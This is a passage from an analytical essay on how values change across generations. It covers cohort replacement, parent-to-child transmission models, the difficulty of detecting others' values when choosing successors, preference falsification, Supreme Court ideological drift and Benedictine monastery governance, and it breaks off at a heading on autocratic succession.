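Researchers will find a lot of change among the living if they study gay rights, but may find very little if they study another issue. Analyses that cover more issues partly solve this problem. In *Cultural Fragmentation or Acquired Dispositions?*, Vaisey and Lizardo (2016) devised a measure of how much period and cohort effects account for change over time. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey summarize the paper as finding that most beliefs in the United States stay fairly stable within cohorts.

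Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey themselves looked at 56 questions that the World Values Survey asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. They fitted two models to each question in each country. The first predicts a person's answer only from their birth cohort. The second also lets each cohort's average change steadily over time. They then calculated

*τ* = variation explained by the first model ÷ variation explained by the second

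If *τ* is close to 1, allowing cohorts to change adds almost nothing. If it is close to 0, cohort differences explain almost nothing.

Answers to most of the questions barely changed over the four decades. Answers about whether homosexuality is justifiable changed most consistently, and in most countries cohort differences explained most of the variation. In the United States *τ* was about 0.67. That seems hard to reconcile with Kranjac and Wagmiller, who attributed more than half of the American change to shifts within cohorts.

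The main reason is that *τ* measures how well a person's birth year predicts their answer, so it includes the gap between old and young people in a single survey as well as change over time. A large gap can push *τ* up even when most of the trend comes from living people changing their minds. In an artificial example from Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, change within cohorts made the population's trend much steeper, yet *τ* was still 0.72. Firebaugh's method is the better guide to how much replacement moved a society's average.

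In *Communism, Conformity, Cohorts, and Categories*, the sociologist James Davis used this more direct kind of decomposition to study Americans' tolerance of communists and atheists, which rose by about 23 points between 1954 and 1972–73. Replacement itself contributed about 5 points and the better education of newer cohorts about 4, together less than half of the rise. *Testing the Demographic Theory of Attitude Change* similarly found that the relevant demographic characteristic could explain about a third of the change in a typical American attitude from 1972 to 1996.

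Generational replacement and period effects (changes in the mood of the times) sometimes move attitudes in opposite directions. *A Generation of Attitude Trends Among U.S. Householders* (Davis, 2011) compared 43 attitudes in the mid-1970s and in 2006–2008. Replacement and rising education made the population more liberal, while period effects made it slightly more conservative. Davis thought the liberalising mechanism was slowly weakening.

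Tiberj makes a similar case for France, where he thinks generational renewal and higher levels of education have produced a large shift to the left. But he criticises Inglehart for neglecting politics, according to a review in Books and Ideas (2026). He argues that politicians take up some values and abandon others, so politics does not simply reflect cultural change.

### Which values change by replacement?

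Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey suspected that people rarely change their minds about things they find hard to discuss. They asked 802 people across the eight countries how hard most people in their country would find it to talk about each of the 56 questions. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide were rated among the hardest in most countries. Topics that were harder to discuss tended to have a higher *τ*, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in difficulty went with an increase of about 0.15 in *τ*.

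The questions on which cohorts changed most were mainly about child-rearing and confidence in institutions. Argentines' confidence in the courts changed around the time of the trials of the country's military dictatorship, and Japanese confidence in the armed forces changed as the government restructured them. Like changes in Americans' confidence in the executive branch, these shifts don't necessarily involve values, so the pattern may partly reflect a difference between values and opinions about how well institutions work.

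Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey offer two explanations for the pattern. Sensitive beliefs may be harder to give up because they are central to how people see the world. Or people may avoid talking about these topics, and so never learn that their neighbours have changed their minds. The second explanation might also account for the American change on gay rights. As more gay people came out, and politicians and churches argued about marriage in public, many families could no longer easily avoid the subject.

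I think the pattern is plausible but not established, because online volunteers rated the topics, the eight countries don't include India, China or any Muslim-majority country, and *τ* has the problem described above.

On some questions, replacement changes very little. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* compared generations of Americans by how many of six situations they think abortion should be legal in, and found relatively little difference. Here *E* − *L* is near zero, so replacement hardly moves the average, much like the churn-only case of the hypothetical town.

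### What if people lived longer?

Suppose that the death rate in the worked case halves, and that the people who live longer as a result shift by 5 points like the other stayers. What happens depends on how many newcomers there are:

| Deaths per 100 adults | Newcomers per 100 adults | Support after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 59.5% |
| 15 | 15 | 54.3% |
| 15 | 30 | 56.3% |
| 0 | 30 | 53.8% |
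| 0 | 0 | 49.0% |

If the number of newcomers also halves, the replacement term falls from 12 points to 6, but the total increase in support shrinks by only a third because more people survive to change their minds. If the number of newcomers stays the same, support rises further. Even with no deaths, it reaches 53.8 percent, because young people still join and the old become a smaller share of the population. Replacement depends on births as well as deaths, which is why Abramson and Inglehart expected the low birth rates of the late 1970s and 1980s to weaken it.

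The slowdown from longer lives may disappear over a longer period. Suppose people become adults at 20 and die at 80, nobody changes their mind, and each year's new adults are half a point more supportive of some norm than the previous year's. One adult in 60 dies each year, and the new adult who replaces them is 30 points more supportive. Average support therefore rises by 30 ÷ 60, or half a point, each year.

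Suppose instead that people die at 140. Once the population has adjusted, only one adult in 120 dies each year, but each is replaced by someone born 120 years later. The gap in support between the two grows to 60 points, so average support still rises by half a point a year. The main lasting difference is that the society's average view is 30 years further behind that of its newest adults, because the average adult is 80 rather than 50.

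All of this assumes that longer lives wouldn't change the values newcomers hold. If people lived to 140, the young would grow up among many more great-grandparents, who might still own the businesses and run the schools. The young might rebel, or they might turn out more like their elders than they do now, in which case longer lives would slow the change in values.

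## Why do new generations not simply inherit the old ones' values?

If all children grew up with exactly their parents' values, and all families were the same size, generational replacement would cause no drift. Children don't inherit values that faithfully, but imperfect copying affects a single family very differently from a country of millions.

### How alike are parents and children?

Smith and Wang (2025), who studied households in Florida, cite research going back to 1968 as evidence of strong continuity between parents' and children's party loyalties. This is only indirect evidence about values, since a daughter can support her father's party but want quite different things from it.

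Parents pass on other habits less reliably than one might expect. In *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, the economists Giuliano and Nunn (2024) analysed American-born people of foreign ancestry who lived with their parents at the time of the 2000 census. Those whose father spoke a foreign language were about 50 percentage points more likely to speak one at home than comparable people whose father did not, and the figure for mothers was almost the same. Since they all lived with their parents, a gap of only 50 points suggests that many answered them in English.

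Children can resemble their parents because of upbringing, genes or shared surroundings. Researchers usually try to separate these by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half. If *r*ᵢ is the correlation between identical twins on some attitude and *r*f the correlation between fraternal twins, then roughly

share of variation due to genes = 2(*r*ᵢ − *r*f)

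share due to shared surroundings = 2*r*f − *r*ᵢ

If the correlation were 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins, genes would account for 40 percent of the differences between people and shared surroundings for 20 percent. The remaining 40 percent would come from measurement error and from experiences that only one twin had. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, the method overstates the influence of genes. It also can't separate what parents teach from what both twins pick up at school, because it counts all of this as shared surroundings.

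*Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes* (2009) reports that family and other shared surroundings are an important influence on adolescents' political attitudes. Genetic influence is sizeable among people in their early twenties who have left home, and it stays stable for the rest of adult life. Parents who want to shape a child's politics permanently can therefore expect much of their teaching to fade, and they cannot choose which genes the child inherits.

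These shares describe differences between people who grew up in the same time and place, so we can learn little from them about why a society's average changes. American opinion on homosexuality, for example, changed far too quickly for genetic change to have caused it.

### A single family line

Suppose that the correlation between parents and children on some value is 0.5, and that grandparents influence their grandchildren only through the parents. The correlation between grandparent and grandchild is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In general, if the correlation between parent and child is *ρ*, then

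correlation after *n* generations = *ρⁿ*

With *ρ* = 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.06 after four generations. If a woman is two standard deviations more traditional than her contemporaries, her great-great-grandchildren will on average be only an eighth of a standard deviation more traditional than their own contemporaries. Even if *ρ* were 0.9, the correlation would fall to 0.35 after ten generations, or about 250 years.

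Small errors in *ρ* have a large effect over several generations. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.5 between parents and children corresponds to a true one of 0.625. The correlation after four generations is then 0.15, more than twice the 0.06 calculated from the observed correlation.

The formula can also fail badly because children inherit their surroundings as well as their parents. Suppose a country has two equally large communities, hill villages where 80 percent of adults put tradition first and port towns where 20 percent do. Every child adopts the view of a randomly chosen adult from their own community, and nobody moves. The correlation between parents and children across the whole country is 0.36, so the formula predicts a correlation of less than 0.02 between people and their great-great-grandchildren. But the actual correlation is still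 0.36, because the descendants live in the same communities and the share of adults who put tradition first in each has not changed.

A founder who wants their values to outlast them may have much more success than their influence over any one child would suggest, if they can keep their descendants in a community that shares those values.

Even a correlation of 1 would not rule out drift, since every child could be exactly one point less traditional than their parent.

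### Why errors cancel out in a large society

The simplest model of imperfect transmission is neutral copying, in which each newcomer copies one randomly chosen member of the previous generation. Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, use this kind of copying to represent people who follow tradition. On average, neutral copying reproduces the previous generation's mix of values.

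Suppose a society has *N* adults, and a share *p* of them put tradition first. When *N* newcomers replace them, each newcomer has a probability *p* of copying a traditional adult. One newcomer's choice has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the new share is the average of *N* independent choices, so

variance of the change in *p* per generation = *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*

The standard deviation, which measures the size of a typical change, is the square root of this. Starting from *p* = 0.5, it comes to the following, in percentage points:

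| Size of group | After one generation | After ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17 | 42 |
| 100 | 5 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Under neutral copying, children copy their values from people at random, so they are no more like their own parents than like anyone else. Every family line loses its values immediately, but the overall mix of values in a society of a million people hardly changes in ten generations. Random copying errors could not have produced anything like the change in American attitudes to same-sex relations.

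In a group of nine, such as a royal council, the outcome is mostly luck. If the members start nearly evenly split, a few generations of random replacement could easily leave them all on one side. A large country can have a very small ruling group, so chance may matter much more for a government's values than for its people's. If the members could reliably test candidates' values before admitting them, they could reduce the role of chance.

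Large societies do change a lot, so something must stop the errors from cancelling out. One possibility is that the errors favor one value. Suppose that 2 percent of the newcomers who would have copied a traditional adult choose personal freedom instead, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. In a society of a million that starts evenly split, the share for tradition falls by one percentage point in the first generation, which is 20 times the typical random change. After ten generations, the share is 41 percent. With a bias of 10 percent, it would fall to 17 percent over the same period.

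Another possibility is that many people copy a few. If a million newcomers all take their values from 100 teachers or broadcasters, values change randomly about as much as they would in a society of 100 people, typically by about 5 points per generation. If a ministry picks the teachers, the selection will probably be biased as well.

In a large society, death makes room for newcomers but doesn't push their values in any direction. That takes another cause, such as a new technology, a school system or a persuasive argument. According to premise 5, much of history's value change comes from mortality and the other limits on control. For large populations, that can be true only in the sense that turnover lets causes like technology, schooling and argument change values faster than they would among settled adults.

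### How a minority can last

Many minorities have persisted, though they should gradually disappear if newcomers tend to adopt whatever most people around them think. Bisin and Verdier write in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization* that the resilience of ethnic and religious traits across generations motivates much of the research on cultural transmission.

*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) explains the inheritance of values by the effort parents make to pass on their own. It assumes that parents have "imperfect empathy", meaning they care about their children's welfare but judge it by their own values. A devout father tries to raise a devout son because he thinks his son will be better off devout.

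Say that the parents' teaching succeeds with probability *d*, which they can increase at some cost to themselves. If the teaching fails, the child copies a random member of society. When the minority's share of the population is *q*,

chance that a minority child keeps the minority value = *d* + (1 − *d*)*q*

When *q* is small, a child whose minority parents fail to pass on their values will almost certainly adopt the majority's, so those parents have a strong reason to try hard. Majority parents can make less effort, because their children will probably learn the same values from the rest of society.

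In a simple version of the model, the best effort for minority parents is *a*(1 − *q*), where *a* measures how much they mind losing a child to the other side. For majority parents it is *bq*, where *b* measures the same thing for them. The minority's share in the next generation is then *q* + *q*(1 − *q*) × (minority effort − majority effort). With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8, this gives:

| Minority's share now | Minority parents' effort | Majority parents' effort | Share in the next generation |
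|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 10.9% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 20.0% |
| 30% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 27.9% |

The minority grows when it is below 20 percent and shrinks when it is above, so it settles at 20 percent. Even at that stable share, with these numbers, only 33 percent of minority children keep the minority value, and two-thirds of the next generation's minority come from majority families. If both sides minded five times as much, the minority would still settle at 20 percent, but 84 percent of its children would keep the minority value.

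The result depends on imperfect empathy, meaning that parents judge their children's welfare by the parents' own values. In another paper, Bisin and Verdier (2001) found that if parents use the children's values instead, everyone's preferences eventually converge.

In the simple version, the minority always settles at *a*/(*a* + *b*), so if both sides mind equally, it grows until it is half the population. For a minority to settle at 2 percent, majority parents would have to mind 49 times as much as minority parents. It seems more likely that parents in a small, devout sect would mind more than the majority, so something else must be keeping such groups small.

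Changing a few assumptions can reverse the central prediction. *Culture* (Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli, 2019) presents a model in which children choose for themselves whether to assimilate. A child weighs the benefits of getting on with the majority against the loss of the family's ways. Parents want the child to keep their values, but they also care about the child's success outside the home.

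In this model, parents in a small minority try less hard to pass on their values, because keeping those values would disadvantage the child more in a society where almost everyone else is different. A minority below a certain size gradually assimilates and disappears, while in a larger one nobody assimilates. A small group can still last if its members live close together, since its children then deal mostly with one another.

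Both models allow minorities to persist, so we can't tell which is right from the fact that many have. A better test would be whether parents in small minorities put more effort into passing on their values than similar parents in larger ones.

### What immigrants' descendants keep

Immigrants' children grow up with one set of values at home and often another at school, so their families are useful for studying whether values persist across generations. Giavazzi and colleagues used 21 waves of the General Social Survey, from 1978 to 2014, to compare Americans of British, Irish, German, Italian, Polish, Scandinavian and Mexican descent. They couldn't follow real families for a century, so they constructed an artificial family for each group. It starts with immigrants born around 1900, continues with immigrants' children born around 1925, and so on to the fourth generation.

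Their results differed a lot between values. By the fourth generation, descendants had moved closest to the American norm on whether other people are trustworthy, helpful and fair. They had moved least on politics and the role of government, sexual morality and abortion, followed by religion. Attitudes to gender were in between, and views on women in the labour market converged faster than views on women in politics.

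Giavazzi and colleagues think their model explains the pattern. Trusting others as much as one's neighbours do is useful at work and in business, so children gain a lot by adapting. Parents probably care more about whether a child keeps their religion, and the child loses little by keeping it. This is plausible, but Giavazzi and colleagues inferred, rather than measured, which values bring the largest gains.

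The ranking isn't entirely settled either. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered only European immigrants, Giavazzi, Schiantarelli and Petkov listed attitudes to premarital sex and redistribution among those that converged quickly. That fits poorly with the later version, in which attitudes to sexual morality and the role of government converged slowly. In both versions, political orientation and some religious and moral values changed slowly.

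Studies that stop at immigrants' children can exaggerate how long inherited values persist. The second generation's trust in other people still closely reflected the country their parents had left, but differences by country of origin were smaller by the fourth generation. These differences may not disappear completely. Giavazzi and colleagues cite Algan and Cahuc's finding that even fourth-generation Americans' trust was associated with the level of trust in their ancestors' country.

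Some of this persistence may also come from how people describe themselves. A fourth-generation American with one Italian great-grandparent can choose whether to mention Italy to an interviewer, and those who do may care most about Italian traditions. If so, the survey doesn't count many assimilated descendants as Italian.

A lasting difference between immigrants' descendants and other Americans shows that ancestry still matters, but it doesn't show that the descendants kept their ancestors' values. Giavazzi and colleagues measured differences from the American norm, which was itself changing. If Polish Americans and everyone else became equally more accepting of premarital sex, the difference between them would stay the same even though the values of both had changed.

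### When tradition is worth keeping

Some attitudes have lasted much longer than four generations. Giuliano and Nunn cite research by Voigtländer and Voth, who found that anti-Semitic attitudes persisted in German towns over 600 years, though less so in towns with more dynamic economies or more foreign trade. Other communities have changed their values almost at once. In the early seventeenth century, Puritans founded a colony on Providence Island, off the coast of Nicaragua, then abandoned their traditional ones and took up large-scale slavery and privateering.

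Giuliano and Nunn try to explain the difference by how much the environment changes between generations. In their model, people choose between two actions, and the state of the world determines which one is right. The right action raises a person's payoff by *β* and the wrong one lowers it by *β*. Between generations, the state is redrawn at random with probability *Δ*. Traditionalists copy a random member of the previous generation, which doesn't reduce their payoff. Everyone else finds out which action is right, which reduces their payoff by *κ*.

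If everyone copied, nobody would notice when the world changed, and copying would become worthless. If few people copy, most of their models have worked out the answer for themselves, so copying is a cheap way to be right. The population settles at the point where both strategies pay equally, with a share of traditionalists equal to

*x* = (*κ* − *Δβ*) / [*κ*(1 − *Δ*)]

With *β* = 1 and *κ* = 0.5, 89 percent of people follow tradition when *Δ* is 0.1, 57 percent when it is 0.3, and none when it is 0.5 or above. People who work things out for themselves also introduce a bias that neutral copying lacks, because they all move in the same direction after the world changes.

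To test the model, Giuliano and Nunn reconstructed how much average temperatures varied across the 70 twenty-year generations from 500 to 1900 in the places where people's ancestors lived. They compared this with how important people in 75 countries said tradition was to them, on a scale from 1 to 6. A country whose ancestral climate was one standard deviation less stable scored about 0.2 points lower, a modest difference. Climate instability alone accounted for about 15 percent of the variation between countries. Neighbouring countries often share both a climate and a history, so the comparison is less informative than 75 independent cases would be.

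Giuliano and Nunn found the same pattern when they compared people of different ancestry living in the same part of the United States. Among immigrants' children and Indigenous peoples, those with ancestors from less stable climates were less likely to speak their ancestral language at home.

These comparisons are in dispute. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, checked the computer code for six of the analyses against the published descriptions and found many mismatches. For example, the analysis of Indigenous languages used the 1930 census, which had not asked which language people spoke at home. It also counted children under five as not speaking an Indigenous language in 1990 and 2000, although those censuses didn't ask about their language. In an early version of their paper, Bertoli and colleagues reported that after they corrected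 what they could, the effect of climate was almost always smaller and no longer statistically significant. The journal version (Bertoli and colleagues, 2026) uses milder wording, describing a "more nuanced relationship".

Giuliano and Nunn reply that their conclusions hold under every change their critics propose, though their new tables support this a little less firmly. When they left out rural residents, one analysis shrank from 83 Indigenous groups to 30 and the estimates became much weaker, as they acknowledge. When they used finer controls for where people live, all four estimates for marriage within the same ancestry were still in the expected direction, but one was not statistically significant and two were only marginally significant.

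The effect seems clearest when parents and children are compared directly. Giuliano and Nunn estimate that having a mother who speaks a foreign language raises the chance that a child speaks one at home by 58 percentage points if the family's ancestral climate has an instability score of 0.2, and by 40 points if the score is 0.4. If each later generation passed the language on at the same rate, the first mother's effect would shrink to about 11 points after four generations in the first case and 3 points in the second. Even for families from the more stable climate, most of her influence would be gone within about a century.

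## Why is it hard to know what other people value?

Parents have to raise the children they get, but a president or the founder of a charity can choose a successor from many adults. This helps only if they can tell which candidates share their values, and according to premise 4 of the argument about death, people can't do this with confidence.

Suppose Clara has spent her life running a school for poor children, and wants to hand it to someone who will put those children ahead of money and prestige. Three candidates promise to do so. Dan is lying because he wants the salary. Ewa means what she says, but she cares more about being admired than she realises. Farid has never had to choose between a poor pupil and a rich donor, so nobody knows what he would do. A good lie detector would expose Dan, but Ewa would pass. Clara could read all of Farid's memories and still not know how he would choose.

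### How well people detect lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, 41 judges each heard 16 short statements, usually half of them true. The judges were right 54 percent of the time, and guessing would have given 50 percent. They tended to believe what they heard, so they recognised 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies.

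More suspicious judges would not have done much better. In studies where judges caught more lies, they usually also disbelieved more truths. Experience doesn't seem to help either. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes another analysis by Bond and DePaulo, in which experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. The best individual judges scored about 75 percent, which is no higher than the luckiest of that many people would score by guessing.

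Other people's values are hard to know partly because liars give few reliable signs. People associate lying with seeming incompetent, according to *Why do lie-catchers fail* (2011), but an honest person can seem incompetent too. Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they have a strong reason to want to be believed. A candidate who truly shares Clara's values may therefore look deceptive because they want the job badly.

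The 54 percent probably understates what a careful founder could do. The judges assessed strangers, typically from less than a minute of speech, and few had any incentive to get it right. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which judges had a polygraph or knew the speaker. Clara can call Dan's former employers, or watch him teach for a year. But Dan has months to prepare, and a claim about what someone cares about is harder to check than a claim about where they were on Tuesday.

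### What a test tells a founder

Even a much better test can leave a founder with the wrong successor if few of the candidates are suitable. Suppose 1,000 people apply to run the school and 20 percent of them share Clara's values. She has a test that 90 percent of these faithful candidates pass, along with 30 percent of the others. Then

share of passing candidates who are faithful = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43 percent

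So a candidate who passes is still more likely than not to have different values from hers. Clara could add a second test, but how much she learns from it depends on who can fool it:

| | Faithful | Others | Share faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Pass one test | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| Also pass a second, independent test | 162 | 72 | 69% |
| Also pass a second test that fools her in the same way | 162 | 240 | 40% |

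In the last row, every pretender who passed the first test also passes the second. Such a test adds nothing at best, and here it makes matters slightly worse because it wrongly rejects another tenth of the faithful candidates. If Clara asks two friends to interview everyone, and both ask why the candidate loves teaching, her situation is probably closer to the last row than to the one above it.

With interviewers as poor at detecting lies as Bond and DePaulo's judges, she would learn almost nothing. If every unsuitable candidate lied, 61 percent of the faithful candidates and 53 percent of the unsuitable ones would pass, and only 22 percent of those who passed would be faithful. If she held ten independent interviews like this and kept only the people who passed all ten, about half of those she kept would be faithful. But fewer than 1 percent of the faithful candidates would pass all ten.

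A perfect lie detector would not solve the problem either, because it would not catch people who are sincerely mistaken about their own values. If half of the 800 unsuitable candidates sincerely believed that they shared Clara's values, as Ewa does, those 400 would pass. One-third of the candidates who passed would be faithful.

Clara might do better by changing who applies. If she halved the salary, many people like Dan would lose interest. If 60 percent of the remaining applicants were faithful, 82 percent of those who passed the original test would be faithful, compared with 69 percent after two independent tests at the old salary. By the same reasoning, it is hard to fill a powerful office with someone faithful, because power attracts pretenders and gives them a reason to prepare well.

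### When a whole country hides its views

People also hide what they want from governments and from one another. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from the public preference they express to others. He calls it preference falsification when the two differ. In his model, people choose what to say in public by adding up two things:

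value of a public stance = effect on reputation + satisfaction of being honest

The effect of a stance on a person's reputation depends on how many others take it. People ignore its effect on the government, because one more voice will hardly change anything.

Suppose ten farmers all privately want their governor gone. One says so openly, whatever the others do. Two would speak up once two others had, another once three had, another once four had, and so on up to a farmer who would wait for nine. At first there is only one critic. Then one of the two farmers who were waiting for two critics quarrels with a tax collector and decides that one is enough. That makes two critics, so the other farmer who was waiting for two speaks up as well. The third critic prompts a fourth, and soon all ten are openly demanding that the governor leave.

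A visitor who counted critics the day before would have concluded that nine of the ten farmers were content. A historian who compared the two days might conclude that the farmers' values had suddenly changed, when the only change was one farmer's willingness to speak.

Kuran thinks something like this happened in Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study described the country as stable and the Shah's position as very secure. The Soviet Union supported him until the last few weeks. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, was surprised too, so poor intelligence sources may not be the only explanation. In the spring of 1978, Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. That December, his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April.

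The surprise is good evidence that observers misjudged what Iranians would do. It is weaker evidence that most Iranians had long been hiding their opposition, since many may have turned against the Shah only during 1978. *Now out of Never* (1991) also uses Kuran's theory to explain the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe. The social scientists Opp, Voss and Gern proposed instead that East Germans protested because they overestimated their chances of success. The political scientist Lohmann, who reviewed their book, thought their survey data inadequate. The two explanations are compatible, because people who have hidden their views may also overestimate their chances when they speak out.

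Preference falsification can also distort the surveys researchers use to measure value change. Some Americans who condemned same-sex relationships in 1990 may have privately seen nothing wrong with them, and some who approved in 2018 may have been hiding their disapproval. If so, part of the measured change among the living was in what people were willing to tell an interviewer.

Kuran suggests that revolutionary governments turn even on people who risked their lives for the revolution, because the new leaders remember how quickly support for the old regime collapsed. But the more severely rulers punish disloyalty, the less they can learn from people's professions of loyalty.

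### Misread nominees or changed minds?

American presidents have better information than most people who try to choose a successor. They can study decades of a Supreme Court nominee's work, and most presidents look hard for a political ally. Once confirmed, a justice serves for life and no longer needs to please the president. If a nominee had only pretended to share the president's views, we would expect to see it in their votes soon after confirmation.

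*Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) used the justices' votes to place each justice on a scale from liberal to conservative in every term from 1937 to 2005. Of the 26 who served at least ten terms, 22 moved significantly. Twelve became more liberal, seven became more conservative, and three moved in both directions.

Epstein and colleagues compared the justices' votes with what newspaper editors had written before each confirmation, to see whether people could have predicted the votes. The editors' assessments were accurate at first. Based on them, Harry Blackmun should have scored 1.69 in his first term, on a scale where higher numbers are more conservative, and he scored 1.86. President Nixon had wanted a moderate conservative and initially got one. In 1972 Blackmun dissented when the Court struck down the existing death penalty laws. By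 1994 he had turned against the death penalty altogether and wrote that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death".

For about ten terms, Sandra Day O'Connor voted much as she had in her first, then gradually moved to the left. If she had retired after a decade, President Reagan's advisers could have concluded that they had chosen exactly the justice they wanted.

Across all the justices, the typical error in predictions based on the editors' assessments was 37 percent larger in the tenth term than in the first. That suggests many justices changed after their appointment, but the editors may also have misread them a good deal. The average squared error, which statisticians usually use to divide error among its sources, rose from about 1.04 to 1.97. If the early errors persisted and later changes were unrelated to them, slightly more than half of the squared error in the tenth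 term was already present in the first.

Some of that early error, though, came from a mismatch between the two scales rather than from misreading. The editors' scale had a fixed top and bottom and the scale based on votes did not, so a very liberal or very conservative justice could be far from the prediction even if the editors had judged them correctly. The numbers are therefore consistent with change having mattered more than misreading, but they don't prove it.

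A change in a justice's views doesn't always mean that the president failed to choose someone who shared his values. Reagan is unlikely to have minded that Antonin Scalia became more conservative. President Eisenhower appointed Earl Warren partly to keep a campaign promise and William Brennan largely to win over Catholic voters, so he was not mainly looking for people who shared his values.

Votes are also only indirect evidence of values. A justice may vote differently because of new colleagues or a new president. If every justice moved equally far in the same direction, the method used by Epstein and colleagues would wrongly attribute the shift to the cases. Farnsworth (2007) criticised this use of the scores in *The Use and Limits of Martin-Quinn Scores to Assess Supreme Court Justices*. According to *Ideological Drift Within the United States Supreme Court*, he objected that the scores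 show changes in behaviour without showing that the changes are important. At least one change probably was important. Epstein and colleagues estimate that O'Connor, with her original preferences, would probably not have provided the fifth vote that upheld a law school's affirmative action programme in 2003.

Blackmun's own remarks suggest that his values may have been still forming, as well as hidden, when Nixon appointed him. In 1983 he told a reporter that he didn't believe he was any more liberal than before. Hugo Black, who moved to the right, likewise denied that his constitutional philosophy had changed. Either these men had applied the same values to new cases, or they hadn't noticed their values changing. Years later Blackmun said he suspected that a new justice's constitutional philosophy is "not fully developed". If his wasn't in 1970, Nixon could not have learned then what Blackmun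 would think about the death penalty in 1994, even by reading his mind.

A trial period may not solve this problem. O'Connor would have passed one lasting nearly ten years, and Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2008) report in *On the Perils of Drawing Inferences About Supreme Court Justices* that specialists have not settled whether a justice's first few terms reliably predict later votes.

### Many handovers in a row

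Clara's successor will eventually need a successor too. Suppose every faithful head of the school has the same chance *f* of choosing another faithful one. If the school needs *n* handovers, then

chance that the school still has a faithful head = *fⁿ*

| Chance of success at each handover | After 10 handovers | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 3% | less than 0.1% | practically zero |
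| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

The first row uses the success rate of Clara's two independent tests. They made her first choice much safer, but they would do almost nothing to preserve her values over ten handovers. Even with a 99 percent success rate at each handover, the school would probably lose her values within 100 handovers. These figures count only mistakes in choosing a head, so the chance that a faithful head changes after being appointed would lower them further.

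The formula also makes strong assumptions. It treats a head as either faithful or not, although real successors may share most of the founder's values. It also assumes that every handover is equally risky, that one mistake doesn't change the chance of another, and that the founder's values never return once lost.

That last assumption is often too pessimistic. A later head might read Clara's letters and decide that she was right. Suppose that *f* is 95 percent, and that an unfaithful head has a 10 percent chance of being followed by a faithful one. The chance of a faithful head after ten handovers is then 73 percent instead of 60, and it never falls below

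0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05) = 67 percent

Over a long period, a modest chance of recovery can matter more than a small improvement in choosing successors. Without recovery, even a 99 percent success rate at each handover would leave the school with less than a 67 percent chance of keeping its values through 40 handovers.

Founders can also spread the risk across several people. Suppose Clara leaves her money to a charitable foundation with nine trustees. If each has an independent 69 percent chance of being faithful, the chance that a majority are faithful is 89 percent. If she used only one test, each trustee's chance would be 43 percent, and the chance of a faithful majority would fall to 33 percent. A board is therefore safer than a single trustee when the founder's individual choices are usually right, but riskier when they are usually wrong. It helps less if pretenders recommend their friends.

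Even faithful trustees may not know what to do when the founder's wishes don't cover a new situation. Suppose that thirty years after Clara's death, the government opens good free schools everywhere. One trustee wants to spend Clara's money on university scholarships and another on school meals abroad. Both share her concern for poor children and can quote her letters, but she never had to choose between these uses. The trustees would face the same difficulty with Clara that she faced with Farid.

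### Five hundred years of monks

Some institutions have survived many handovers from one generation to the next. In *Monastic Governance*, Inauen, Rost and colleagues (2010) studied Benedictine monasteries in Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria and German-speaking Switzerland, which lasted almost 500 years on average. Only a quarter broke up because of agency problems, which arise when people who are supposed to act for others serve themselves instead. They attribute this to the monks' own motivation and the monasteries' internal controls.

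If an abbot served for 20 years on average, 500 years would involve about 25 handovers. For three-quarters of monasteries to get through them all without breaking up over agency problems, each handover would need a nearly 99 percent chance of avoiding such a break-up. The selection test alone probably didn't achieve this. A candidate spent a trial period as a novice before taking vows, and a monk gave up marriage and private property, which would have put off many people who didn't share the monastery's aims. Clara would rely on a similar effect if she cut the salary. The other monks could also watch an abbot after his election, which would help if he changed.

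The 99 percent figure measures survival, however, and a monastery can survive while its values change. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) reports that some abbots and monks enriched themselves, and many such cases would not have ended in closure. A monk who stole from his abbey at fifty may have joined for the money, or he may have been sincere at twenty and lost his vocation later. We can't tell which from how long the abbey lasted.

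Rost, Inauen and colleagues (2010) list groupthink, the danger of dictatorship and the lifelong commitment among the drawbacks of the monks' methods in *The corporate governance of Benedictine abbeys*. Groupthink could make it harder to know what the monks valued, because a novice who sees everyone agree has a reason to hide his doubts, much as Kuran's citizens did.

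## Does a regime change its aims when its ruler dies?

In an autocracy, one person may direct the whole state, so a single death can suddenly remove a set of values from power. If death causes much value drift anywhere, it should do so in autocracies.

After a ruler dies, the regime may fall, meaning that a different group takes power or governs by different rules. The regime may also survive but adopt new policies, or its new leaders may want different things from the ruler they replaced. A new ruler who empties the prisons may care more about mercy than his predecessor did, or he may think prisons waste money. Researchers have good data on whether regimes survive, some on policy, and very little on what rulers value.

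### Caplan on succession

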